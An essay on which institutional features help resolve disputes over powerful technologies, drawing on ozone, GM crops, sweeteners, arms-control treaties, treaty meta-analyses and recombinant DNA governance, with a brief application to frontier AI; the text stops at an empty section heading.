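# Institutional Features That Help Resolve Disputes over Powerful Technologies

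## What a technology dispute is and what counts as resolving it

A technology governance dispute is a lasting disagreement among states, firms or publics over whether, how fast or under what rules a technology may be developed or used. *Controversies involving science and technology* (Giere, 1987) covers American disputes from the Second World War onwards. Military technology came first, with disputes over fallout, the test ban treaty and antiballistic missiles. Later disputes concerned civilian projects such as nuclear power and the supersonic airliner, and then research itself, including molecular biology. A purely scientific disagreement, like the one over continental drift, falls outside the definition because it is not about the development or use of a technology.

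Some of these disputes ended in agreements that still hold, and others have gone on for decades. Institutional features may explain part of the difference. These are the parts of an agreement or organisation that its designers can choose, such as a permanent forum or a right to inspect.

The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is the standard example of success. Manufacturers once put these chemicals in refrigerators, firefighting foam and hairspray, and they thinned the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to phase them out in steps. According to WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, the treaty has ended over 99% of the production and consumption of the chemicals it controls. Steinbrecht, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect the ozone layer to take another few decades to recover fully, but hardly anyone argues for making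 the chemicals again.

The dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, has not been resolved. American farmers grow them widely, the European Union allows very few to be grown, and a World Trade Organization ruling did not end the dispute between the United States and the EU. Americans also disagree among themselves. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites Pew Research Center findings, announced in 2015, that 88% of the scientists surveyed and 37% of the public said GM foods were safe to eat.

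### Four sources of dispute

People can fight over a technology because they disagree about the facts, hold different values, gain at each other's expense, or don't trust each other to keep their word. These disputes call for different remedies, and applying the wrong one causes trouble. Research may help with a dispute about facts, open political argument with one about values, compensation with one about losses, and monitoring with one about trust.

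A government order can't settle a factual dispute, such as whether a product causes cancer. It can take the product off the shelves, which may be enough when the dispute is about who gets to decide. In 1969 the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate as a suspected cause of cancer. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* ("How do controversies end?"), recounts that within 72 hours Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow without running their own tests. Spain kept selling it in soft drinks. The experiment behind the ban had used a ten-to-one mixture of cyclamate and saccharin, an older sweetener, rather than cyclamate alone. Doubts then moved to saccharin, whose safety came under renewed attack in the United States in 1977.

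The reverse mistake is to aim research at a dispute about values, as has happened with GM crops. A philosopher of science writing in Issues in Science and Technology sat on the board of an Indiana food co-operative where biologists and other members wanted much the same things: local food, few synthetic chemicals, and no industrial agriculture. But they split over GM crops. The philosopher argues that the real disagreement is about what food is for. Supporters tend to take for granted a system in which food is a commodity judged by yield and cost, while many critics want one in which food is valued for its place in a culture and an ecosystem. In the usual safety test, laboratory rats are fed the product for 90 days. A longer or better test might satisfy a toxicologist who doubts the method, but it would not address the objections of a critic who opposes the farming system.

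*Technology Wars* (Mandel 2005) offers some evidence of how entrenched such positions become. Mandel counted every benefit and risk of GM products that 28 American interest groups named in their literature. Twenty-three groups listed only benefits or only risks, and two listed equal numbers of both. The count covers claims by campaigners and lobbyists, so it doesn't show what ordinary people think. Money, as well as values, may also explain some of the one-sidedness (the Biotechnology Industry Organization listed thirty benefits and three risks). Still, if the dispute were mainly about evidence, one would expect more groups to name both benefits and risks.

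Gains and losses drove the early dispute over saccharin. Constantin Fahlberg, one of its two discoverers, went into business with it and in 1886 carried out toxicity studies at a Berlin hospital, with results that favoured the sweetener. According to Vallverdú, state sugar monopolies still saw saccharin as a threat to an important source of revenue, and bans followed across Europe. Better safety data could hardly have won the sugar producers over, because saccharin was a greater competitive threat if it was safe. Only something that addressed the money they stood to lose could have changed their position.

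The remaining obstacle is trust. Suppose several governments agree on what a shared database of genetic sequences could do, all want one, and would all benefit if everybody contributed. Each may still withhold its data. Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, points out that opening up data can expose commercially valuable information, and that a state may be at a disadvantage unless the others share too. More research doesn't help, since nobody disputes the facts. A payment alone doesn't help either, because a government can take the money and publish only half of its data.

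Real disputes mix the four, and some scholars doubt that anyone can separate them. Martin, a social scientist who studies scientific controversies, describes a school of thought that divides a long-running controversy into a dispute about knowledge, which science can settle, and a social dispute, which may continue indefinitely. The usual example is adding fluoride to drinking water. On this view, trials have shown that it is safe and protects teeth, so social scientists need only explain why people still oppose it. A rival school argues that social pressures also shape what scientists accept as fact.

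A dispute over past temperatures shows how values can influence the answer to a technical question. Issues in Science and Technology reports that two critics of a well-known climate reconstruction focused on the risk of accepting a false estimate, while two climate scientists who answered them also weighed the risk of rejecting a true one. How much proof people demand depends partly on whether they think needless limits on fossil fuels or unchecked warming would be worse.

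The four sources help identify which remedy fits a dispute, even though they can't classify every statement in a debate. A rough test is to ask what would change a party's position: a new finding, a different goal, a payment, or proof that the other side is complying. If it would really take proof of compliance, another expert panel will probably achieve very little.

### Resolution, closure and abandonment

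Disputes also end in different ways, and the terms for these endings are muddled. *Scientific controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987) collects the results of a project on the subject that the philosophers Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan led between 1978 and 1982, with case studies ranging from a disputed cancer drug to nuclear power. In one chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, Beauchamp (1987) complains that the ordinary word "closure" covers both a final resolution and an ending that stops short of one. He treats closure as an outcome, the termination of a controversy, and distinguishes it from the process that leads there.

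According to Vallverdú's summary, Beauchamp distinguishes five ways a dispute can end. A decisive argument may settle it. The participants may reach a consensus that the results are good enough, or they may follow a procedure set in advance and then consider the matter closed. They may lose interest, which Beauchamp calls natural death. Or they may negotiate a deal that suits them all.

Ernan McMullin, another contributor to the volume, distinguished three ways a dispute can end. In Vallverdú's account, McMullin uses "resolution" only for disputes that evidence and reasoning settle. "Closure" means that something outside the science ends the dispute, such as a new law or a court decision. "Abandonment" means that the participants forget the dispute or die.

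McMullin's scheme sorts endings by their cause. That suits a historian of science, but what the parties do afterwards matters more for governing a technology. Resolution, in this wider sense, is an end to a dispute in which the main parties accept a rule or procedure and keep acting on it, whether or not they agree on the underlying question. Closure is any ending, including one by exhaustion, force or loss of interest. Every resolution is a closure, but many closures, such as abandonment, resolve nothing.

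The dispute over vitamin C and cancer shows the difference. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, held that very large doses could control the disease. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit, and he attacked both. In one reading that Martin sets out, the medical establishment ended the dispute by denying Pauling a platform and blocking further trials, without disproving his specific claims. If that reading is right, this was closure by force. If it is wrong and the trials were sound, the dispute may have been resolved in McMullin's sense, but not in the wider sense, because Pauling never accepted the procedure.

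Problems can still arise after a dispute is resolved. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), a scientist who calls the Montreal Protocol a success also mentions "emerging threats to ozone recovery". Governments can address such threats through the treaty without reopening the dispute over whether to have one.

A harder case is a state that signs a treaty and secretly breaks it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. By the definition, the dispute is not resolved, because a main party has accepted the rule on paper but is not acting on it. Observers can therefore believe for years that a dispute is over and be wrong. A signature is weak evidence of resolution, much weaker than continued compliance that others can check.

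The other case is a dispute that ends because a substitute makes the technology obsolete. Nobody has accepted a rule, so this is only closure. The distinction matters when the substitute runs out. Saccharin comes close to a natural experiment, with sugar as the substitute. European governments that had banned saccharin brought it back in both world wars, when sugar was scarce, and some banned it again between the wars. Substitutes can also help bring about a real resolution by making a rule easy enough to accept. The test for resolution is whether the parties would still follow the rule if the substitute became scarce or expensive.

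### The commitment problem

Mistrust can wreck a deal that everybody wants. In a commitment problem, a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Rabitz starts from the usual explanation that such problems are common between states because no central authority can enforce their obligations.

Suppose two states, A and B, can each hold back on a dangerous technology or race ahead with it. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

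| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B both prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to a race (1 each). But A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B. So even if they promise restraint, each sees that the other would gain by cheating, and they end up with 1 each. Neither has to be malicious or misinformed for this to happen.

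Whether the two states face a commitment problem depends almost entirely on the value of racing alone, which is 4 in this example. If it were 2, racing alone would be worth less than mutual restraint, and a state that expected its rival to hold back would do best to hold back too. Both states would still need reassurance, since each would race if it expected the other to, but neither would be tempted to break a working deal. Two experts can therefore agree on the logic and still disagree about whether a given technology poses a commitment problem, because they disagree about how much the winner of a race would gain.

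Inspection lowers the average payoff from cheating. Suppose A cheats and B catches it with probability *p* before the advantage is secure. B then races too, which leaves A with 1. Cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* to A on average, or 4 − 3*p*, which falls below 3 once *p* is greater than one third. If A also pays a penalty of 2 when caught, the average becomes 4 − 5*p*, which falls below 3 once *p* is greater than one fifth. An inspection system that deters cheating for a modest prize can fail to deter it for a much larger one. If the prize for racing alone rises from 4 to 10, with no penalty, the average is 10 − 9*p*, and B must catch cheating more than seven times in nine.

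Repetition also helps. If the states face the same choice five times, and one betrayal ends all trust, a state that cheats at the start gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 8, while steady restraint gets it 15. A state still gains by cheating in the last round, so repetition works best when nobody knows which round is the last. The argument fails if a state can win the whole contest with the first betrayal, because there are no later rounds in which to punish it.

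Rabitz notes the objection that governments may keep rules because they regard doing so as proper conduct, not because they calculate payoffs like this. A payoff table can include that motive. If a government loses 1.5 in shame or reputation by breaking its word, racing alone is worth only 2.5 to it, which is less than restraint is worth. But Rabitz also holds that norms have more effect where the material incentive to break them is weak. If racing alone were worth 10 before the deduction, subtracting the same 1.5 would not change the government's choice.

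### What designers can choose

The chance of detection and the size of a penalty are features because negotiators can influence them when they draft an agreement. Scope and depth, which Rabitz uses to compare institutions, are also features. Scope is how much the rules cover, and depth is how precise and binding they are and how much support and compliance machinery they have. Conditions are what the designers have to take as given: how many parties there are, whether substitutes exist, and how power is distributed. Two governments can watch each other more easily than fifty can, and a strong state can refuse inspectors whom a weak one has to let in.

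People can easily credit an institutional feature with a result that came from favorable conditions. Relatively few companies made the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and replacements were within reach. The Montreal Protocol may have succeeded because it was very well designed, because its task was easy, or quite possibly for both reasons. The same clauses may work much less well for a technology with many makers and no substitute.

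The line between an institution's features and the conditions its negotiators face moves. Rabitz observes that a treaty can steer investment, as the Paris climate agreement does when its net zero target makes renewable energy look less risky. A clause written today can therefore produce the substitutes that later negotiators take as given. Negotiators can also begin with a small club and let others join. Rabitz concedes, too, that some institutions may be the unplanned result of many separate actions rather than anyone's design. It makes sense, then, to draw the line at the moment of drafting and count as a feature whatever the negotiators can still change.

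Disputes over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, have all four sources. Researchers disagree about whether people could keep control of systems far more capable than today's, and about how soon anyone will build them. People who agree on the odds may still differ over how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research, and over who has the right to take it on everyone's behalf. The leading firms and countries would lose money and influence if development were limited, while a freeze could lock in their lead over everyone else. A developer willing to slow down if its rivals did can't be sure that they would, since much of the work happens inside private data centres. Even an excellent joint study of the risks would not remove that uncertainty.

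## What statistical studies of treaties show about institutional design

If most of the disputes that ended well had an inspection system, that would not prove that inspections helped, because favourable conditions might explain the same result. To find out whether inspections helped, researchers have to estimate how those disputes would have gone without them. Political scientists cannot assign inspections to disputes at random, as medical researchers do with treatments, so they compare existing agreements and try to allow for the differences between them.

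*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a study of the global tobacco treaty, points out that many national anti-smoking policies work, but that this does not show whether the decision to adopt the treaty reduced smoking. Governments could have passed the same laws without it. Even when a treaty succeeds, its success does not show which clauses were responsible. Mitchell, a political scientist who compares environmental agreements, thinks researchers now know enough to move from asking whether particular agreements had any influence to asking which had more, and why.

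### A review of 224 studies

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. They found that treaties had mostly not achieved their aims, except for those on trade and finance, which had consistent evidence of the intended effects.

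*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, describes a sample of treaties among more than two countries in six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Technology is not a separate field. A treaty on a weapon or a chemical could be counted under security or the environment, but the breakdown by field does not distinguish it from other treaties there. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and the sample includes only those whose effects have been measured in numbers. These results are therefore not a sound basis for estimating the success rate of an AI agreement.

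The team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the number of standard errors between an estimate and zero, to compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration. But a Z-statistic rises with the precision of an estimate as well as with the size of the effect, so it is a poor guide to how much difference a treaty made.

Some results look odd. Membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a trade treaty, was associated with less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them. If so, some of the apparent harm may come from which governments sign the treaty rather than from its effects.

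For the five fields outside trade and finance, the team looked at four mechanisms: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without it. The team had set out its plan to compare enforcement mechanisms in a protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so the finding is less likely to be a chance result from many comparisons. However, the protocol's examples of enforcement include "naming and shaming", while the later summary mentions sanctions and expulsion, and the finding could change depending on what counts as enforcement.

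The result for oversight and transparency is weaker evidence against verification than it seems. Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, and Poirier and Hoffman allow that some of these treaties may lack rigorous studies. Averages can also hide the effects of combining mechanisms. In the commitment problem, detection deters cheating because the other side reacts to it. A clause that exposes cheating and a clause that punishes it might therefore each do little alone and a lot together, and comparing each mechanism separately would miss this.

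The team also found that treaties from economic organisations such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies and human rights organisations did not. Effects seemed to shrink as the negotiating forum grew, perhaps because satisfying more countries requires a weaker text. But the WTO negotiates trade treaties, so part of this pattern may just reflect the earlier result about trade treaties.

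Hoffman reports that studies measuring a treaty's effects from signing found larger effects than those measuring from ratification, and that studies measuring from entry into force found none. The effects found from ratification were much smaller. He takes this as evidence that treaties work by socialisation, meaning that governments absorb a norm while they negotiate it. This is hard to reconcile with the result on enforcement, since a treaty's penalties can't normally apply before it is in force, though governments may prepare for penalties they expect. Governments may also sign treaties when they are already about to change their behaviour, which would explain the pattern without socialisation.

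### Two databases of environmental regimes

A regime is the set of rules and bodies through which states manage a shared problem. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares two projects that scored regimes for effectiveness. The Oslo-Seattle Project, whose results Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published as *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), covers 14 regimes, including the ozone regime and two non-environmental regimes, on nuclear non-proliferation and satellite telecommunication. The International Regimes Database covers 23.

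These numbers are too small for most statistical methods, so both teams split their regimes into components and periods. This gave Oslo-Seattle 44 cases, 37 of them usable for studying effectiveness. The database has 92 elements. Two experts independently coded 80 of these and a single expert coded the other 12, which makes 172 entries. The sample is effectively smaller than 172, because two experts' opinions about the same part of a treaty are not separate pieces of evidence.

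The scores are expert judgements. Oslo-Seattle coders compared what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the regime, and with the best outcome the parties could have reached together. The coders therefore had to judge what the regime changed, the hardest causal question, before any statistical analysis began, and the results can be no more reliable than those judgements.

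*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* explains that a problem is benign when the parties want the same thing and becomes more malign as their interests diverge. Using the Oslo-Seattle data, Underdal reported that the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one when a regime with high problem-solving capacity dealt with a well-understood problem that was not malign. The odds were one to eight when a low-capacity regime dealt with a malign, poorly understood problem.

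These odds correspond to probabilities of 95% and 11%. The gap is large, but three things change at once, and two of them are conditions rather than institutional features. The third, capacity, is only partly a matter of design. It includes decision rules, which negotiators choose, but also the distribution of power and the skill and energy of the leading figures, and a treaty can't prescribe skill.

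Breitmeier and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these ingredients using partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after allowing for a third, on a scale from −1 to 1. Knowledge had the strongest correlation. In the Oslo-Seattle data, a regime's contribution to knowledge had an average partial correlation of 0.59 with changes in behaviour. The researchers also searched for combinations of conditions associated with success. A solid understanding of the problem appeared in every such combination in the database and in all but one in the Oslo-Seattle data, although it did not guarantee success by itself.

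In the database, regimes whose rules the experts rated as deep or dense had better compliance (0.40) and did more to improve the underlying problem (0.33). Legal force had almost no relation to compliance (0.05) and a negative relation to improvement (−0.27). This may be because governments avoid binding themselves to demanding rules, but the data give only weak evidence that binding regimes have shallower rules.

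Majority voting did somewhat better than unanimity, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. It seems to help where the states pressing for action are strong enough to win the vote. Enforcement and the softer approach of managing problems jointly did about equally well, though most of the regression results leaned towards enforcement. This result is much less clear-cut than Hoffman and colleagues' result.

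The two bodies of research also differ on whether environmental agreements have any effect. Breitmeier and colleagues conclude that regimes matter, sometimes greatly, whereas Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect from environmental treaties. The findings probably differ partly because the teams used different evidence. Experts may notice effects that a statistical study misses, or they may be too generous to regimes they have spent years studying.

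The database contains 80 instances in which states met or exceeded a regime's requirements. The experts judged that the regime had a large causal impact in 52 of them. In the other 28, more than a third, they did not consider the regime a major reason for the states' behaviour.

Another gap concerns how long success lasts. When Breitmeier and colleagues used their model to predict changes within regimes over time, it predicted improvement fairly well but missed every decline. Resolution requires the parties to keep acting on a rule, so a model that can't predict when a regime will weaken is little help in judging which settlements will last.

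### The selection problem

States can comply with a treaty because it requires little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) used this point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* to answer scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had noticed that states comply with most treaties and that punishment plays little part in it. Those scholars concluded that treaties need good management more than enforcement: better ways of resolving disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

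Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose what their treaties require, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

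The difficulty of what a treaty attempts depends on what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which is how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. (Rabitz uses "depth" differently, for the strength of the rules themselves.) They illustrate it with a model of two countries whose tariffs both start at 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country expects two periods of punishment for cheating, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model, but in general, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as a treaty requires more, so deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

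Several famous agreements look shallow by this measure. SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%, roughly in line with what both sides already planned. Most of the early cuts in emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, which slightly weakens the usual account of that treaty as a success. But this evidence covers only the treaty's first years, and it does not show that governments would have ended nearly all production without the treaty.

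Some evidence conflicts with this finding. Arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, as Downs and colleagues acknowledge. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been less of a departure than they seemed. That is plausible, but it also shows that depth is hard to measure, because after the fact one can nearly always argue that the parties would have done the same thing anyway.

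Studies of a single feature face the same problem. Governments with little to hide may readily accept inspectors, and may already have been close to a settlement. Consider a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 50 easy and 50 hard, in which 80% of the easy disputes and 20% of the hard ones settle, whatever the design. The parties adopt verification in 40 of the easy disputes and 10 of the hard ones.

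| | Easy disputes settled | Hard disputes settled | All disputes settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With verification** | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| **Without verification** | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

With or without verification, easy disputes settle 80% of the time and hard ones 20%. Someone who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that verification more than doubles the chance of settlement.

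The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Suppose the parties adopt verification mainly where it is needed, in 10 easy disputes and 40 hard ones. Suppose also that it now doubles the settlement rate in hard disputes from 20% to 40%, while easy ones stay at 80%. With verification, 8 of 10 easy disputes and 16 of 40 hard ones settle, or 48% overall. Without it, 32 of 40 easy disputes and 2 of 10 hard ones settle, or 68% overall, so verification looks harmful even though it helps a great deal. If Downs and colleagues are right that deep agreements need more enforcement, comparisons of enforcement clauses may well have this second bias, and the real benefit could be larger than the one Hoffman and colleagues found.

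Drafters don't choose treaty provisions at random. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), used a random sample of agreements to study which problems lead states to choose which provisions, and she has also studied withdrawal clauses with Nau. Random sampling avoids the bias of studying only famous treaties, but it doesn't remove selection by the states themselves. If states fit provisions to problems, agreements with and without a given provision already differ before anyone signs them.

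All of these samples also include only agreements that were reached. When talks fail because negotiators demand inspections and don't get them, there is no treaty to code. Arms control agreements are so rare that Coe and Vaynman have tried to explain why, and in that field the missing cases may outnumber the rest. A feature could work well in the treaties that include it and still have prevented many others from being concluded.

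### Matched cases and traced mechanisms

Causal claims are still possible. In the worked example, sorting the disputes by difficulty was enough to show that verification didn't help. Real disputes don't come sorted this way, so a researcher has to match them on what made them easy or hard, such as the number of parties, the availability of substitutes, the gain from cheating and the level of mistrust. These factors have to be measured using evidence from before the outcome, such as early estimates of what compliance would cost, since it is circular to call a dispute easy because it settled.

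It is even better to compare two different rules for the same problem. Downs and colleagues discuss one such case, which Mitchell had studied earlier. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge, and discharges ran at between three and thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then began to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect even though the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. The industry and the pollution were the same as before, so it's hard to argue that the second rule succeeded because the problem was easier.

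Researchers can also trace how the second rule worked. Inspectors in port can see whether a ship has the right tanks, while discharges happen at sea, where they are harder to observe. Ports could turn away or detain a tanker that lacked the certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. If this explains the change, there should be evidence in what shipowners wrote and ordered at the time. The number of detentions would be weaker evidence, because ports rarely need to detain tankers when the threat of detention is effective.

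A rival explanation is that shipowners began to care more about pollution in the 1970s. If so, they should have begun to respect the discharge limits at about the same time, which a researcher could check. Easier inspection and a costlier penalty were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated in this case. Supporters of the managerial view treat the case as a success for transparency, while Downs and colleagues also credit enforcement.

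The details of a case can also rule out an explanation. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, did not define "naval base" or "fortification", so vague wording might explain some of Japan's construction on Pacific islands. But it can't explain why an Italian cruiser and a Japanese cruiser were each 20% larger than announced, because a ship's tonnage is not a matter of interpretation.

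Breitmeier and colleagues recommend using statistics to find associations and case studies to examine the mechanisms behind them. Good evidence that verification helps would include minutes showing that a government dropped its objection to a deal once it had secured inspections, or records showing that a would-be violator held back for fear of being caught. Researchers should also find a similar dispute that had no inspections and went worse. They have to look just as hard for failures, including disputes that collapsed despite inspections and those where the demand for inspections prevented a treaty.

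## Standing bodies

A standing body is a permanent forum with fixed membership and a continuing mandate. Such bodies suit this kind of comparison because the same body has sometimes settled one dispute and failed to settle another under identical rules. An ad hoc conference breaks up after dealing with one matter, so nobody is responsible for a problem that turns up a year later. Courts are usually permanent, but judges decide disputes, while the members of a standing body represent or advise the parties. A hotline only carries messages. The one that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 let their leaders reach each other in a crisis, but it gave nobody the job of resolving the cause afterwards.

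### The argument for a permanent forum

The argument has four premises:

1. Every agreement leaves some questions open.
2. Reopening the negotiations for each question is costly and politically exposed.
3. A permanent forum lowers that cost and keeps a record of the answers.
4. The parties will use the forum in good faith.

If all four are true, parties with a standing body should settle more of their small disagreements before these grow into reasons to abandon the deal.

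Agreements leave questions open, as the Washington Naval Treaty did with the meaning of "naval base", and technology adds questions that no drafter could have foreseen. But some gaps are deliberate, because negotiators who can't agree on a point may choose a vague phrase so that they can sign. The standing body then has to deal with a real disagreement that the negotiators didn't settle.

Reopening talks can also be slow and risky. The United States and the Soviet Union spent almost seven years negotiating SALT II, and the US Senate never ratified it. Once one clause is open, each side is tempted to bring up others. Unlike a routine meeting, though, a long negotiation gets the attention of people with the power to make concessions.

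Regular sessions make it easier to raise a complaint, partly because complaints are ordinary business there, while asking for a special meeting is closer to an accusation. Officials can also look up what their predecessors agreed, which matters when governments change every few years. The drawback is that a forum that is easy to use can become a place to leave disputes that nobody wants to deal with.

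The assumption that the parties will act in good faith is doubtful. Good faith here means only that each party would rather keep the agreement than win the particular point, even if they aren't candid or don't like each other. A standing body can't do much to create that preference. If it works only when the preference already exists, its successes may be better evidence of good relations than of the body's own value.

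### The Standing Consultative Commission

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. In the treaty, the two governments also agreed to create a Standing Consultative Commission, and that December they signed a memorandum setting out how it would work. Each appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, who met at least twice a year. They could take up complaints about compliance, exchange information, agree on procedures for dismantling weapons and discuss amendments. The meetings were private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

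One early American complaint concerned a Soviet radar. The treaty banned both sides from testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", but they had not agreed on exactly what that meant. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw what looked like a radar from the SA-5 anti-aircraft system tracking long-range missiles during test flights. Such tests might have helped Soviet engineers turn an anti-aircraft system into a missile defence. The Americans raised the matter in the commission in 1975. The Soviet side denied any breach, but the tracking soon stopped, and in 1978 the commissioners agreed on a more precise definition of the banned tests.

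The Soviet engineers may simply have finished their work, in which case the commission deserves no credit for the end of the tracking. The definition is stronger evidence that the commission helped, because two governments don't write a joint text by coincidence. The Soviets also complained that shelters over American missile silos hid construction work from satellites, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

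But the commission failed to resolve the dispute over the radar at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty required any new radar for early warning of a missile attack to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because one deep in the interior could help direct a missile defence. In 1983 American intelligence found a very large radar under construction in central Siberia, far from the border it faced. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. The Americans did not believe them, and years of discussion in the commission changed neither side's position. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it.

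The commission's rules were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the different results. Relations were much worse in 1983 than in 1975. Backing down was also more expensive, because it meant demolishing a huge installation instead of switching off a radar during tests. Critics in the Reagan administration already saw the commission as a place where American complaints disappeared. After the administration published its accusation early in 1984, the Soviet side could not retreat quietly. The Soviet leadership finally changed, and by 1989 it wanted better relations and new arms agreements more than it wanted the radar.

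The commission seems to have been good at clearing up ambiguities and getting easy corrections, but bad at dealing with a deliberate violation. It had no power to penalise anyone, and judging by Hoffman and colleagues' review of treaties, a body without that power is unlikely to achieve much. In fairness, the commission was never meant to replace the threat behind the treaty, which was that the other side would build defences and more missiles of its own. The treaty survived the Krasnoyarsk dispute and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

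### Recombinant DNA

In recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, scientists join DNA from different organisms, usually inside bacteria. In the early 1970s the standard host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could escape from a laboratory and spread.

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also called for an international conference and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October.

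About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if precautions matched the estimated danger, but that researchers should not yet attempt the most hazardous experiments. Asilomar was a one-time conference that produced a statement of principles. A standing committee at the National Institutes of Health first met the day after the conference and spent most of the year turning those principles into rules. When many biologists attacked one draft as weaker than the Asilomar agreement, the committee rewrote it.

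NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. They sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and required some researchers to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They banned a few kinds of experiment. NIH could withdraw funding from an institution that broke the rules, but it could only ask private companies to comply.

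In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it. The next year the council allowed the work under somewhat stricter conditions. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

Meanwhile, the evidence of danger weakened. At a 1977 meeting, infectious disease specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* had lost so many of the traits it would need to colonise people that it was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that mice exposed to the bacteria almost never became infected. On the committee's advice, NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and again over the next few years. By the early 1980s researchers could do most of these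 experiments with ordinary precautions, so the dispute over laboratory work can be considered resolved.

Strict rules were easier to accept in 1976 because a committee could revise them. Scientists who thought the danger was imaginary had reason to put up with burdensome precautions if new evidence could lead to their removal. NIH could also tighten the rules again, which gave people who feared the research a reason to let it go ahead. If Congress had written the containment levels into a statute, each relaxation would have needed another vote, and legislators rarely gain much from voting to loosen a safety rule.

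It is still uncertain how much the committee contributed. Britain also had a standing advisory group, which included trade unionists, and it relaxed its rules too, so comparing the two countries can't separate the effect of a standing body from the effect of reassuring evidence. Conditions were also unusually favourable. Nobody had a serious accident, a single agency paid for much of the American research, and scientists could test the main fear fairly cheaply. If the mouse experiment had confirmed that fear, the same committee might have faced a much longer dispute.

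The committee also did worse outside its own field. It was staffed mainly to judge laboratory risks, but in 1983 it approved an outdoor test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, sued with several allies, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. The committee couldn't settle the wider argument about genetically modified crops either.

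### Two bodies that stalled

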